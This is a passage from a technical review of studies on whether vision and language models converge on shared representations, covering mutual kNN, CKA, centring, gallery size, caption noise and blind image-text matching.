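That comparison probably overstates the gain. The paper uses the final layer by default, but it reports that prompt tokens align best at intermediate layers, while generated tokens do well in late ones. Comparing each at its own best layer would be fairer. Generating text also changes more than the pooling, because the model can add knowledge about the subject that the caption doesn't mention.

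*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) compares averaging over generated tokens with averaging over the caption itself, using one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on six datasets. Averaging over generated tokens tended to raise CKA for short captions, while averaging over the caption was generally better for long ones. Wikipedia was an outlier where using generated tokens raised CKA by an exceptionally large amount, so it is a poor guide to other datasets.

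Embedding models avoid the problem because they are trained to output one vector per text. Much of the early evidence of similarity between modalities came from encoders of this general kind. Huh and colleagues cite concurrent work by Maniparambil and colleagues (2024), who found that vision encoders trained well on large datasets were highly similar to language encoders, whether or not the vision training used labels or captions.

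### Class tokens and image patches

For images, the usual choice is between the class token and an average over patches. The average gives every part of the picture equal weight, so for a photo of a small dog on a large lawn, it mostly represents grass. A class token can give the dog more weight if the model has learned to do so in training.

Some training objectives, such as MAE's, don't directly require the class token to summarise the image. The low alignment of MAE models in the original study could therefore partly reflect the use of the class token. Scoring the same models on averaged patch tokens would test this.

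SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that learns from captioned pictures, has no class token in the versions that *To Align or Not To Align* used, so the researchers averaged over patches instead. The scores were consistent with CLIP's. This suggests that the pooling method matters little, but SigLIP and CLIP differ in other ways that could have hidden its effect.

### Extreme values and the mean

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. If one dimension has very large values for every item, it accounts for most of the inner product and most of each length, so all items look nearly identical.

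Suppose a model represents each item by two numbers. The first is always 100, and the second is positive for animals and negative for vehicles. The dog is at (100, 1), the wolf at (100, 4), the lorry at (100, −1) and the car at (100, −4). The table gives the dog's cosine similarity to the other items for the original vectors, the vectors with every value capped at 4, and the original vectors minus their mean, (100, 0).

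| Pair | Original | Capped at 4 | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–wolf | 0.9996 | 0.857 | 1 |
| Dog–lorry | 0.9998 | 0.882 | −1 |
| Dog–car | 0.9988 | 0.514 | −1 |

In the original vectors, the dog's nearest neighbour is the lorry. Capping spreads out the similarities, but the lorry is still nearest. Subtracting the mean makes the wolf nearest. A stricter cap of 2 would also make the wolf nearest, with a similarity of 0.949 for the wolf and 0.6 for the lorry, but it would cut the wolf's informative second value from 4 to 2.

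The original cap, at the 95th percentile, affects more than a few extreme values. It alters 5 per cent of all entries, or about 38 in a vector of 768 numbers and 205 in one of 4,096. If the entries followed a normal distribution around zero, a cap on the top 5 per cent of absolute values would start at about two standard deviations. Some of the capped entries may distinguish an item from the rest. Repeating the study with a cap at the 99.9th percentile would show how much this affects the results.

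The order of the steps can also matter. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* caps values and then scales each vector to length one, while Koepke and colleagues do the reverse. Capping after normalising shortens some vectors more than others, which skews inner products towards the longer ones unless the researcher normalises again.

### Why centring needs a second normalisation

Centring, or subtracting the mean, doesn't change the distances between items. In the example, the dog is 3 away from the wolf and 2 away from the lorry before and after centring. Cosine similarity does change, because it depends on angles measured from the origin, and centring moves the origin to the middle of the data. For vectors of length one, ranking by distance or by cosine similarity gives the same neighbours. Centring therefore affects the neighbour lists only if the researcher then compares angles or rescales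 the vectors to length one.

This second scaling magnifies any noise in items close to the average, because it stretches their very short centred vectors to length one. The dog in the example is only slightly on the animal side, but after rescaling it looks as typical an animal as the wolf. The mean also depends on the dataset. If every picture showed an animal, centring would remove most of what animals have in common.

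Bangachev and colleagues measured the combined effect of centring and renormalising on their 435 pairs of models. On COCO, mutual kNN at $k=10$ rose for every pair. Across two other datasets and eight measures, including debiased CKA, alignment improved for nearly every pair. The gain in mutual kNN can't come from a higher chance score, because $k$ and the number of items stayed the same.

The authors interpret the mean as a model-specific bias that hides the structure models share. The CKA result suggests that rescaling also matters. Linear CKA already subtracts the mean, so its gain must come almost entirely from rescaling every centred item to the same length.

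Centring removes what all items have in common but keeps any direction along which they vary a lot. This can matter a great deal, as Sun and colleagues found when they tried to match images to texts using only the distances within each set, with no known pairs. The method worked on COCO but failed on photographs from Flickr30k, environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans.

On the CT scans, the strongest correlation between a direction in the image vectors and one in the text vectors was 0.87. But all the shared directions together accounted for only 0.5 to 10.5 per cent of the variance in the image vectors. If they account for 5 per cent, then 95 per cent of the average squared distance between two scans' vectors comes from variation that the reports don't share.

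The researchers then stretched the shared directions eightfold, which left the correlations essentially unchanged. After they corrected directions that came out reversed, matching succeeded on all four datasets where it had failed. On COCO, shrinking the same directions to a quarter of their original scale made matching fail. Finding the shared directions required paired data, so this would not be a fair cleaning step before measuring alignment. But it shows that two models can encode the same information and still produce different distances between inputs because they weight that information differently.

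### Effects on the trend and the ranking of models

Token pooling can affect some models' scores more than others and so change the trend, as the weak result from the unprompted last token shows. It can also change which language model looks closest to vision. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* reports that, on COCO, Qwen3-8B with generated tokens matched one version of DINOv2 better than two embedding models did, although embedding models generally did better with long captions.

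The search over layers is less of a concern for the trend in mutual kNN, because that trend remained after a calibration that repeats the whole search on shuffled pairs. Using only the last layer instead could still change the models' ranking, since some models may specialise more than others in next-token prediction there.

Centring raised the scores of all 435 pairs, but it leaves the trend unchanged only if weak and strong models gain about equally. If a small language model with a large common component rose from 0.08 to 0.12 while a larger model rose from 0.12 to 0.13, the gap between them would shrink from 0.04 to 0.01. Rerunning the original 204 pairs with centred vectors would show whether anything like this happens, and it would need no new data or models.

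## Changing the neighbourhood size and the amount of data

An item's nearest neighbours depend on what else is in the gallery. A gallery of 1,024 Wikipedia items may include only one lighthouse, in which case both models' lists of its neighbours contain only vaguely similar items. Koepke and colleagues tested whether image and language models still agree when much closer matches are available.

### The scaling experiment

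The researchers kept the original 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger galleries. One series of galleries grew to 1 million items from the English part of WIT. The largest gallery held 15 million items from LAION-400M, a collection of web images with captions. The researchers mainly compared DINOv2-base with OpenLLaMA-3B. Because the queries stayed the same, any change in the score had to come from their neighbours.

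The table gives the scores for the smallest and largest galleries. The last column is the score divided by the chance level, which is $k/(n-1)$, as before.

| Gallery | k | Share of gallery | Mutual kNN | Chance level | Score ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.98% | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.098% | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.00007% | 0.008 | 0.0000007 | 12,000 |
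| 15 million | 1 | 0.000007% | 0.001 | 0.00000007 | 15,000 |

As the gallery grew, agreement nearly disappeared when $k$ was fixed, but stayed roughly level when $k$ was set to $n/100$ so that the neighbour lists grew too. Chance overlap doesn't explain the fall, since correcting for it changes the scores by at most 0.009.

The scores for 15 million items rest on very few matches. With 1,024 queries, a score of 0.001 at $k=1$ is a single match. Koepke and colleagues illustrate one match at this size, a Turkish miniature of the Battle of Nicopolis that is a near-duplicate of the query. If that is the single match, the two models never shared a nearest neighbour that was more than a near-duplicate. The score of 0.008 at $k=10$ is about 82 shared neighbours out of 10,240.

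The pattern also appears with other models. On the Wikipedia galleries, the researchers tried a larger OpenLLaMA, Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, DINOv2-giant, Pixio (another self-supervised vision model) and CLIP. Agreement at fixed $k$ fell each time, even for CLIP, which learned from captions. It also fell in the video and audio galleries, which were smaller.

In the April 2026 preprint, Koepke and colleagues called the evidence for convergence "fragile" and suggested that the capability trend might result from using a sparse gallery. In the revised version, which is milder, they call the evidence "substantially weaker than subsequent work suggests" and accept that the capability trend persists in a large gallery when $k$ grows in proportion.

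### Why k and n have to be read together

The same metric with the same $k$ measures agreement at very different scales when the number of items changes. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent of 1,024 items, but the nearest 0.00007 per cent of 15 million.

Suppose every gallery is a random sample from one large population of items. The nearest 1 per cent of a small gallery and the nearest 1 per cent of a large one then cover about the same region around the query. A larger gallery gives a more precise estimate of the overlap between two models' regions, but doesn't change the overlap. Mutual kNN is therefore roughly a function of $k/n$, so taking 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is about the same test as taking 10,000 out of a million. A larger gallery also lets researchers measure mutual kNN at smaller values of $k/n$.

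The stability of the score at $k=n/100$ is therefore almost a mathematical necessity. Two models that agreed very little would also have a stable score, but a lower one. The informative results are the level of the score and how it changes as $k/n$ shrinks.

The LAION gallery does not fit the assumption of a single population. Its most common repeated captions were "Patent Drawing" and "Throw Pillow", so it may contain fewer close matches for a Wikipedia query than its size suggests. Moving from Wikipedia to LAION changes the kind of data as well as the amount, so the Wikipedia series is the cleaner test. In that series, the score at $k=1$ fell about fiftyfold between 1,024 and 1 million items.

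### Closer neighbours and near-duplicates

Koepke and colleagues checked that neighbours get closer as the gallery grows by measuring the average cosine similarity between the queries and their neighbours.

| Model | Gallery | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 0.799 | 0.717 |
| DINOv2 | 1 million | 0.906 | 0.888 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1,024 | 0.502 | 0.400 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 million | 0.757 | 0.701 |

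The candidates also become harder to separate. For DINOv2, the gap between the two columns shrinks from 0.082 to 0.018. With near-ties like these, a tiny difference between two models can change which items are on the list.

The April preprint gives examples of how neighbours get closer as the dataset grows. One query has the caption "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog", a Dutch island. In a set of 1,024 items, the language model's ten nearest neighbours included a Swiss mountain and a boulevard in Vienna. In a set of a million, five of the ten were about Schiermonnikoog, including a map and a satellite image, and the other five were lighthouses elsewhere. The second list is much better, but a vision model would not put a map next to a photograph of a lighthouse.

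Another query is a photograph of a 2004 Volvo S80 from behind. In the million-item gallery, the language model's nearest neighbour was the caption of a photograph of the same kind of car in the same town, which differed from the query's caption only in having "Front" instead of "Rear". A vision model sensitive to pose would match the query to a different car seen from behind. Both matches are sensible, but the score counts them as a mismatch.

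Duplicates would distort the results in the opposite direction. If the gallery contained a copy of the query's picture with the same caption, both models would put it first, and the match would not be evidence of how they organise the world. The researchers reduced every picture to a 64-bit fingerprint of its broad pattern of light and dark, and treated two pictures as duplicates if their fingerprints differed by at most two bits. Removing these duplicates cut the Wikipedia pool from about 3.6 million items to 2.5 million, and the LAION pool from 20 million to 17.9 million. They then removed exact repeats of captions and drew the final galleries at random from what was left.

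The filter missed some copies, such as crops shifted by a few pixels. According to Koepke and colleagues, most of the matches they found at 1 million and 15 million items were copies like these. The true agreement on the closest neighbours is therefore probably even lower than the scores.

### Neighbourhoods of a fixed radius

A researcher can also fix how similar an item must be to count as a neighbour, rather than the number of neighbours or their share of the gallery. Koepke and colleagues call this "variable $k$". In each model, they set a query's cut-off at, for example, its similarity to the tenth-nearest other query. Every gallery item at least that similar to the query is a neighbour. The cut-offs stay the same as the gallery grows, so the neighbourhoods in both models gain items.

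The two models' neighbourhoods can now differ in size, so the score divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of items in either neighbourhood:

$$\text{variable-}k\text{ score}=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{|A_i\cup B_i|}$$

Here $q$ is the number of queries, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two neighbourhoods of query $i$. These scores are generally lower than ordinary mutual kNN scores. For example, two lists of ten that share two items have a mutual kNN of 0.2 but a variable-$k$ score of 2/18, or 0.11.

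On ImageNet photographs, the variable-$k$ score stayed stable as the gallery grew, while fixed-$k$ scores fell. The sampling argument predicts this, because a fixed radius covers the same region regardless of gallery size. When the gallery and queries come from the same population, variable $k$ and proportional $k$ measure almost the same thing.

Setting $k=n/100$ and using a fixed radius would give different neighbourhoods for Wikipedia queries in the LAION gallery. With $k=n/100$, every query has 150,000 neighbours, even if only 1,000 items in the gallery resemble it. A fixed radius lets $k$ vary by query and would include only those 1,000, so it would be the better way to compare the Wikipedia and LAION results.

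### Pairs of models that share a modality

Scores might fall in a large gallery for any two models, because picking the same item out of a million is hard. To check this, Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of models that read the same kind of data. At $k=1$, OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B had a score with each other of between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size, and DINOv2-base and DINOv2-giant had one of between 0.35 and 0.45. Same-modality scores fell by at most a factor of two over the range where the image-text score fell by a factor of fifty. According to the main text, these controls extend to 15 million items, but the plotted results are for the Wikipedia gallery, which stops at 1 million.

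This shows that mutual kNN does not always collapse in a large gallery. But models from the same family are an easy comparison. The two OpenLLaMA models learned from the same text, and the developers of DINOv2 trained the base model to imitate the giant one. The comparison of DINOv2 with CLIP is stronger evidence, because those models had different training data and objectives. They agreed less than the same-family pairs, but their agreement still held up much better than agreement between image and text models.

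### The capability trend in a large gallery

The convergence claim is about a trend, so the effect of gallery size on the trend matters more than its effect on any one score. With 1,024 items and $k=10$, Koepke and colleagues reproduced the original result: better language models aligned more closely with DINOv2. When they increased the gallery to a million items but kept $k=10$, the gap between language models narrowed and the trend disappeared. When they also raised $k$ to $n/100$, or 10,000 neighbours, the trend returned and largely matched the original.

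The return of the trend supports Huh and colleagues' result. Better language models still agree more with the vision model when a far larger gallery gives a more precise measure of the same 1 per cent neighbourhoods, so the result didn't depend on which 1,024 items happened to be in their gallery.

The trend's disappearance at fixed $k$ is harder to interpret because all the scores are then close to zero. Suppose a weak language model scores 0.08 in the small gallery and a strong one scores 0.16. If both scores fall to a tenth of that, the gap between them shrinks from 0.08 to 0.008 and the trend looks flat on the same axes, even though the strong model still agrees with the vision model twice as often as the weak one. Comparing ratios, or plotting the scores on a logarithmic scale, would show whether the trend has disappeared or only shrunk.

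A score near 0.01, measured from 1,024 queries with ten neighbours each, has a sampling error of at least 0.001. That is small enough to detect a twofold difference but too large to rank similar models. The experiment could instead use 100,000 of the million items as queries, which would cut the error by a factor of ten.

### Local or coarse

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* concludes that models converge on local neighbourhoods, because the trend in mutual kNN remained after calibration while most of the trend in CKA disappeared. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are not meaningfully local. They argue that the remaining agreement is on coarse categories and collapses in fine-grained neighbourhoods.

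Part of this dispute is about words, because both teams are describing the same measurement. The nearest 1 per cent is local compared with CKA, which uses every pair of items, but coarse compared with the nearest 0.001 per cent.

Researchers also disagree about what happens when the neighbourhood is smaller than 1 per cent of the gallery, and the Aristotelian hypothesis goes beyond its evidence here. The main mutual kNN results from Gröger and colleagues use $k=10$ with 1,024 items, so each neighbourhood covers about 1 per cent of the gallery. At that scale, a lighthouse can have a Viennese boulevard as a neighbour, and two models that share this neighbour don't necessarily agree on fine detail. The hypothesis would be easier to defend if it specified the scale at which neighbourhoods converge.

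The claim that models share only coarse categories is also too strong. Suppose two models agreed on broad groups of items but ordered the items within each group at random. If their ten nearest neighbours came from a group of $m$ items, the two lists would overlap by a fraction $10/m$ on average. The small-gallery score of 0.135 would then require groups of about 74 items, or 7 per cent of the gallery. In a gallery of 15 million, groups making up the same percentage would hold about 1.1 million items, and the score would drop to 0.000009. The actual score of 0.008 is nearly 900 times as high.

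To produce 0.008 this way, each group would need to contain about 1,250 items, or one in every 12,000. That is a finer division than ImageNet's, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. At least some of the shared structure therefore seems to be much finer than broad categories.

Near-duplicates are a weak point in this calculation. The score doesn't show whether the 82 or so shared entries are spread thinly over many queries or concentrated in a few queries with many surviving copies. Someone could find out in an afternoon by inspecting the entries. If most were copies, there would be little evidence left for shared fine structure.

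The revised paper's comparison with chance appears to contain an error. Koepke and colleagues put the score of 0.008 at about 800 times chance for 15 million items, but chance at $k=10$ is 10/15,000,000, which makes the score 12,000 times chance. The figure of 800 comes from dividing by 0.00001, the chance level for 1 million items.

The researchers argue that this ratio is irrelevant, since identical representations would agree at every scale. They are right about the strong form of the hypothesis. Perfect agreement would give a ratio of $n/k$, or 1.5 million, and 12,000 is under 1 per cent of that. But the ratio is evidence that the shared structure is not purely coarse. If it were, the ratio would have stayed at about 14 instead of rising to 12,000.

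Koepke and colleagues also suggest that the "local" trend, which survived calibration, and the "global" trend, which vanished, both reflect the same coarse overlap. This doesn't explain why calibration affected them so differently. In the earlier example of two distant groups, CKA was close to 1 while mutual kNN was 0.02, so the measures can differ widely even at a coarse scale. But with only 12 language models, the evidence that the two trends differ at all is weak.

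### One caption is a noisy account of an image

When two vision models or two language models are compared, both receive the same input. When a vision model is compared with a language model, the vision model receives an image and the language model receives one person's description of it, which someone else would have written differently. This difference alone could make image-text scores fall in a large gallery while same-modality scores stay stable.

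A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose every item has a true position on a line from 0 to 1, and the image model records it exactly. Each caption shifts the position at random by up to 0.001 in either direction, and the language model records the shifted position exactly. The two models organise the world in the same way, and their records differ only because of the tiny errors in the captions.

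With 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours lie within about 0.005 of the query. The caption errors are much smaller than that, so mutual kNN is above 0.9. With a million items, the ten nearest lie within 0.000005. The language model's list of neighbours is close to a random draw from the 2,000 or so items whose true positions could have produced similar captions, and the score falls to 10/2,000, or 0.005. With $k=n/100$ instead of ten, the score is above 0.9 again. Two image models would score 1 in every case. Noise in the captions therefore reproduces the main pattern of the scaling experiment without any difference in how the models organise their inputs.

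The same reasoning applies to real representations. Let $x$ be an item's image vector and $y$ its caption vector. Once the neighbourhoods are much smaller than the noise, the expected score is approximately

$$\text{mutual kNN}\approx\frac{k}{n}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

The fraction measures how much more likely the two vectors are to occur together than they would be if images and captions were paired at random. It doesn't depend on the size of the gallery. So whenever each vector has some variation that can't be predicted from the other, the score at fixed $k$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/n$, however much the two have in common. The ratio of score to chance levels off, at 500 in the example. Plotting this ratio against gallery size for the real models would show whether it has levelled off for them.

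Differences in organisation needn't drive the score to zero. Two models might place items on a plane using the same information, except that one stretches the plane fourfold in one direction. If the items are spread evenly, a circle of neighbours in one model corresponds to an ellipse in the other, and the two shapes overlap by 59 per cent whether the gallery has a thousand items or a billion. The steady scores of the same-modality pairs look like this case. An image-text score that keeps falling fits better with one model having information that the other lacks, such as the pose of the Volvo or the name of the island. Real representations have many more dimensions than a plane, though, so a score might fall for a long time before levelling off.

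Koepke and colleagues instead read the fall as a sign that the two modalities organise the same world differently. They tested one version of the noise explanation by having a Gemini model write a new caption, averaging 478 words, for almost every picture in the million-item gallery. The scores rose overall but still fell as the gallery grew, so short captions aren't the whole explanation. However, a long caption is still only one description of the picture, and even a little remaining noise is enough to make the score fall in a large enough gallery.

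Noise could also explain why the capability trend disappears at fixed $k$. A better language model can't recover a detail that the caption leaves out. In very small neighbourhoods, such details decide the order of the neighbours, so good and mediocre language models would score almost equally badly. In larger neighbourhoods the missing details matter less, and a better reading of the caption can still raise the score.

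### A control with two captions

A researcher could measure how much of the fall comes from the captions by giving the same language model two independent sets of captions for the images and computing mutual kNN between the two sets of representations, at the same gallery sizes as before.

| Comparison | What differs between the two sides |
|---|---|
| Two vision models, one picture | The model |
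| Two language models, one caption | The model |
| One language model, two captions | The account of the picture |
| Vision model and language model | The model, the modality and the account |

The scaling experiment covers every row except the one with two captions. If the score for two captions fell as steeply as the image-text score, noise in the captions would be enough to explain the drop. If it stayed near 0.6, the score for the two OpenLLaMA models, while the image-text score collapsed, caption noise would not explain the drop, and the cause would be a difference between the modalities or the models. An intermediate result would give a realistic ceiling for the image-text score at each gallery size.

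The captions would have to come from people who had seen the picture but not each other's text. Wikipedia could be a starting point. Koepke and colleagues found 24,853 images there with at least five different captions, which they used for a separate test of several captions per image. But editors often copy and adapt captions from one article to another, which would make two captions more similar than independent ones. Running the same captioning model twice has a similar problem, because both captions would reflect that model's tendencies.

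An easier check would be to add noise to the same-modality control. One vision model could process the original pictures while another processed cropped or blurred versions, or different photographs of the same objects. If this modest change made their agreement fall sharply in a gallery of a million items, the steady scores of the existing controls would depend heavily on both models receiving identical input.

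## What a low alignment score means

At the original study's top score of 0.16, an image model and a language model share between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain. More than a year later, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, found no accepted standard for interpreting such scores.

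An alignment score becomes informative when compared with other scores, such as those between unrelated models or between two good models that read the same input. Researchers can also examine what the alignment can be used for.

### Chance and the scale of the score

Chance explains little of the overlap. The correction for chance that Koepke and colleagues use lowers their score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B from 0.135 to 0.126, and the original study's score from 0.16 to 0.152.

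The scale makes a score of 0.16 look worse than it is. For any one query, each model gives every other item a similarity to that query. The table shows how much the nearest 1 per cent of items in one model would overlap with the nearest 1 per cent in the other if the two models' similarities followed a joint normal distribution with a given correlation.

| Correlation between similarities | Expected overlap |
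|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 |

An overlap of 0.16 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55, which most people would call moderate. Even at a correlation of 0.9, almost half of the neighbours differ. The conversion is rough because real similarities don't follow a normal distribution exactly, but it shows why a score of 0.16 doesn't mean "16 per cent aligned".

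### What two models of the same kind score

The same-modality ceiling is the score of two good models that both process images or both process text. For mutual kNN on the 1,024 Wikipedia items, Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision models scored between roughly 0.48 and 0.68, and pairs of language models scored higher. Even two vision models don't reach a perfect score of 1, so the corrected score of 0.152 is better judged against the vision ceiling. It is 22 to 32 per cent of that ceiling, compared with 15 per cent of a perfect score.

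That percentage also depends on the scale. The conversion in the table gives the vision pairs correlations of about 0.87 to 0.95, and 0.55 is around 60 per cent of those values.

The ceiling has to be measured on the same items as the score. Pairs of vision models scored almost the same on ImageNet photographs with one picture per class as they did on Wikipedia. With twenty pictures per class, they scored 0.73 to 0.82, because an item's neighbours in both models could all be other pictures of its class.

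### The ImageNet study

Koepke and colleagues made a more detailed comparison using the ImageNet validation set, whose 1,000 class labels let them separate agreement about classes from agreement about pictures within a class. The photographs are also close together in DINOv2's representation space. With 49 pictures per class, the average similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour was 0.887, nearly as high as the 0.906 in the million-item Wikipedia gallery.

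ImageNet has no captions, so a Gemini model wrote them. For each picture, it produced seven descriptions in a single reply, ranging from one sentence of under 15 words to a text of at least 1,000 words. Its instructions were to describe only what was visible. Several of the main analyses use the 500-word version.

The researchers compared DINOv2-base with 12 language models and measured the ceilings on pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. They chose the best layers for each pair separately and calibrated the scores by shuffling. RSA used 15 pictures per class. For within-class RSA, they compared distances only among pictures of the same class, and for between-class RSA, they replaced each class with its average.

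| Measure | What it compares | Image-text score as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | All pairs, mostly along the main directions | 83–92% |
| RSA | The ranking of all distances | 51–58% |
| Within-class RSA | Distances between pictures of one class | 77–85% |
| Between-class RSA | Distances between class averages | 84% |

The last figure compares an image-text score of 0.79 with 0.94 for the weakest pair of vision models.

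Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities share a coarse layout but organise fine structure differently. The gap between CKA and RSA fits this conclusion, but the within-class result doesn't fit it well, because agreement about pictures within a class comes about as close to its ceiling as agreement about whole classes. Disagreement within classes can't explain the low overall RSA either, because with 15 pictures per class, only about one pair of pictures in 1,070 comes from the same class.

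Most of the disagreement must therefore concern individual pictures from different classes. For example, a vision model might place a picture of a dog on a beach close to a picture of a boat because both show the sea, while a language model keeps their captions apart because one is about a dog and the other is about a boat. Averaging over all the dog pictures would remove the effect of the beach, which could explain why class averages agree so much better.

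How low a score looks also depends on the ceiling it is compared with. Two vision models from the same family reached an RSA of about 0.95, but DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 reached only about 0.82. In one analysis with 500-word captions, DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B had an RSA of 0.55, which is 58 per cent of the higher ceiling and 67 per cent of the lower one. The lower ceiling is fairer, since an image model and a language model never belong to the same family. Less closely related vision models might have an even lower RSA.

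### Agreement in the top three eigenmodes

Koepke and colleagues split each representation into eigenmodes to find where the representations agree. They start with the vectors for all the pictures and subtract the average vector from each. The first eigenmode is the direction along which the pictures differ most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. In a set of photographs, one mode might run from animals to man-made objects, although many modes have no simple name.

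Each mode gives every picture a position, and these positions can be compared across models even when the models have different widths. Let $u_i$ be the list of positions along mode $i$, scaled to length one, and let $\hat\lambda_i$ be the variance along that mode, divided by the length of the list of all variances. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}=\sum_{i,j}\hat\lambda_i^X\,\hat\lambda_j^Y\,\left(u_i^{X\top}u_j^Y\right)^2$$

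If one mode has ten times the variance of another in both models, it gets a hundred times the weight. RSA ranks all the distances and counts them equally, so low-variance modes can determine the order of nearly tied distances.

The researchers took 5,000 pictures, five per class, with their 500-word captions. They kept only the largest modes of each model, recomputed the distances and measured RSA again. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B peaked at 0.75 with three modes and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. CKA fell by only 0.01, because those three modes account for 80 per cent of its weight, though they account for only 27 per cent of the variance in one model and 31 per cent in the other.

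Pairs of models that share a modality showed almost no such fall, 0.02 for vision and 0.003 for language. The researchers tested each of the 12 language models on single pictures and on class averages, and agreement peaked at three modes in 23 of the 24 cases. The fall was 0.10 to 0.25 for single pictures and 0.05 to 0.08 for class averages.

The smaller modes contain meaningful structure rather than noise. The distances from a model's top three modes correlated at only about 0.7 with the distances from its full representation, and the correlation rose as more modes were included. Koepke and colleagues say that "the other modality never matches" the structure in these smaller modes.

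That is probably too strong. We can treat each model's distances as the sum of a part from the top three modes and an uncorrelated part from the rest. The top three modes would then contribute $0.75\times0.71\times0.69$, or 0.37, to the full correlation, where 0.71 and 0.69 are the correlations between each model's top-three distances and its full distances. If the remaining modes shared nothing, RSA would have fallen to 0.37. It fell only to 0.55, so the remaining parts must correlate at about 0.36.

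This calculation is approximate because RSA uses ranks and one model's main modes might match some of the other's minor ones. It still suggests that the shared structure extends well beyond three directions.

### Missing information or different organisation

Alignment scores may fall short of the ceiling for the same two reasons they may fall in large galleries. The captions may leave out information that the vision model uses, or the models may organise the same information differently. Huh and colleagues suggested that the information shared by the two inputs limits alignment. They gave the example of a total solar eclipse, which language may never fully describe, but didn't know whether this limit mattered in practice.

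Varying caption length helps separate the two explanations. If omissions cause the gap, longer captions should close it. The language ceiling is a control because it would drop if long captions made language models behave erratically.

The ceiling stayed high at every caption length. Image-text agreement rose with longer captions but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, or at about 100 words within classes. The researchers found the same pattern on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with generated captions, where RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 before levelling off at about 250 words. They conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the representations are organised.

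In the Wikipedia test, pairs of language models had an RSA of 0.92 to 0.99 on the generated captions, but a pair from different families reached only 0.75 on the original ones. Some of the gap between 0.16 and the ceiling therefore comes from original captions so terse that even language models represent them differently.

Captions from a single model can't fully settle the question. The plateau shows that longer captions from Gemini stop raising the alignment score, but not that they contain everything the vision model uses. Gemini wrote all seven versions in one reply, so the longer ones may mostly elaborate on objects that the shorter ones already mention. If Gemini doesn't detect the exact layout of a scene, a longer caption won't include it.

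Token pooling could also produce a plateau. If token vectors are averaged, a decisive five-word phrase contributes only about 1 per cent of the vector for a 500-word description. Better pooling might let longer captions help more.

Testing the captions themselves would be more convincing. People, or a strong multimodal model, could read a caption and try to pick out the right photograph from the 50 in its class. If they usually failed, the captions would still be missing important information. If they succeeded with 250-word captions while alignment had stopped rising, the case that the models organise information differently would be much stronger. For future work, Koepke and colleagues propose a stricter test of reconstructing the picture from the text alone.

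### Matching images to words without paired examples

If two models arrange the same things in similar ways, it should be possible to match their representations without knowing in advance which ones correspond. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried this with more than 30 vision models and 27 language models in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*.

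They averaged a vision model's vectors over all the pictures in a class and a language model's vectors over several phrases naming that class. This gave one table of distances between groups of pictures, $X$, and another between class names, $Y$. They then looked for the assignment $\pi$ of names to groups that made the two tables as similar as possible:

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_\pi\sum_{i,j}\ell\left(X_{ij},\,Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)$$

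Here $\ell$ is a penalty for a mismatch between two distances. If one group of pictures lies close to another and far from the remaining eight, its name should also lie close to that other group's name and far from the remaining eight names.

Ten classes allow 3,628,800 assignments, few enough to check them all. A random assignment gets 10 per cent of the names right on average, and most of the vision models did better. DINOv2 did best. It got 80 per cent right on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and 100 per cent on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. The training method mattered more than model size.

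The researchers also built a classifier that needs no labelled pictures. They sorted the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten clusters automatically and matched the cluster centres to the class names. The best combination of models classified 51.1 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

Larger sets of classes were harder to match. For ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100, which have 100 classes each, Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairing to select the subsets whose distances agreed best. Many of these subsets with fewer than 40 classes gave accurate matches, but accuracy fell as the subsets grew. Large matchable sets therefore exist, but finding them this way requires the true pairing.

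Some failures may come from the search for an assignment rather than from the representations. On one ten-class problem, a fast approximate method got 38 per cent of the names right on average, while the exact solution got all of them right. The number of possible assignments grows so quickly with the number of classes that even the researchers' improved method could guarantee the best answer only up to 40 classes.

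Blind matching is impressive evidence because, in the ten-class tests, the method has no access to the answers. But it uses class averages, and Koepke and colleagues also found high agreement between those. It doesn't show that anyone could match a particular photograph to its caption.

### The functional-map study

In *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, Sarkar (2026) tried to match individual pictures between DINOv2 and a small text encoder, MiniLM, using 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k. Each picture's text vector was the average over its five captions.

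Functional maps come from computer graphics, where researchers use them to match three-dimensional shapes. For each model, Sarkar linked every item to its 15 nearest neighbours to form a network, then computed patterns that vary smoothly across it. A functional map is a table of numbers that translates the image model's patterns into the language model's. Sarkar fitted it to a limited number of known picture-text pairs and used it to find the right text for each picture.

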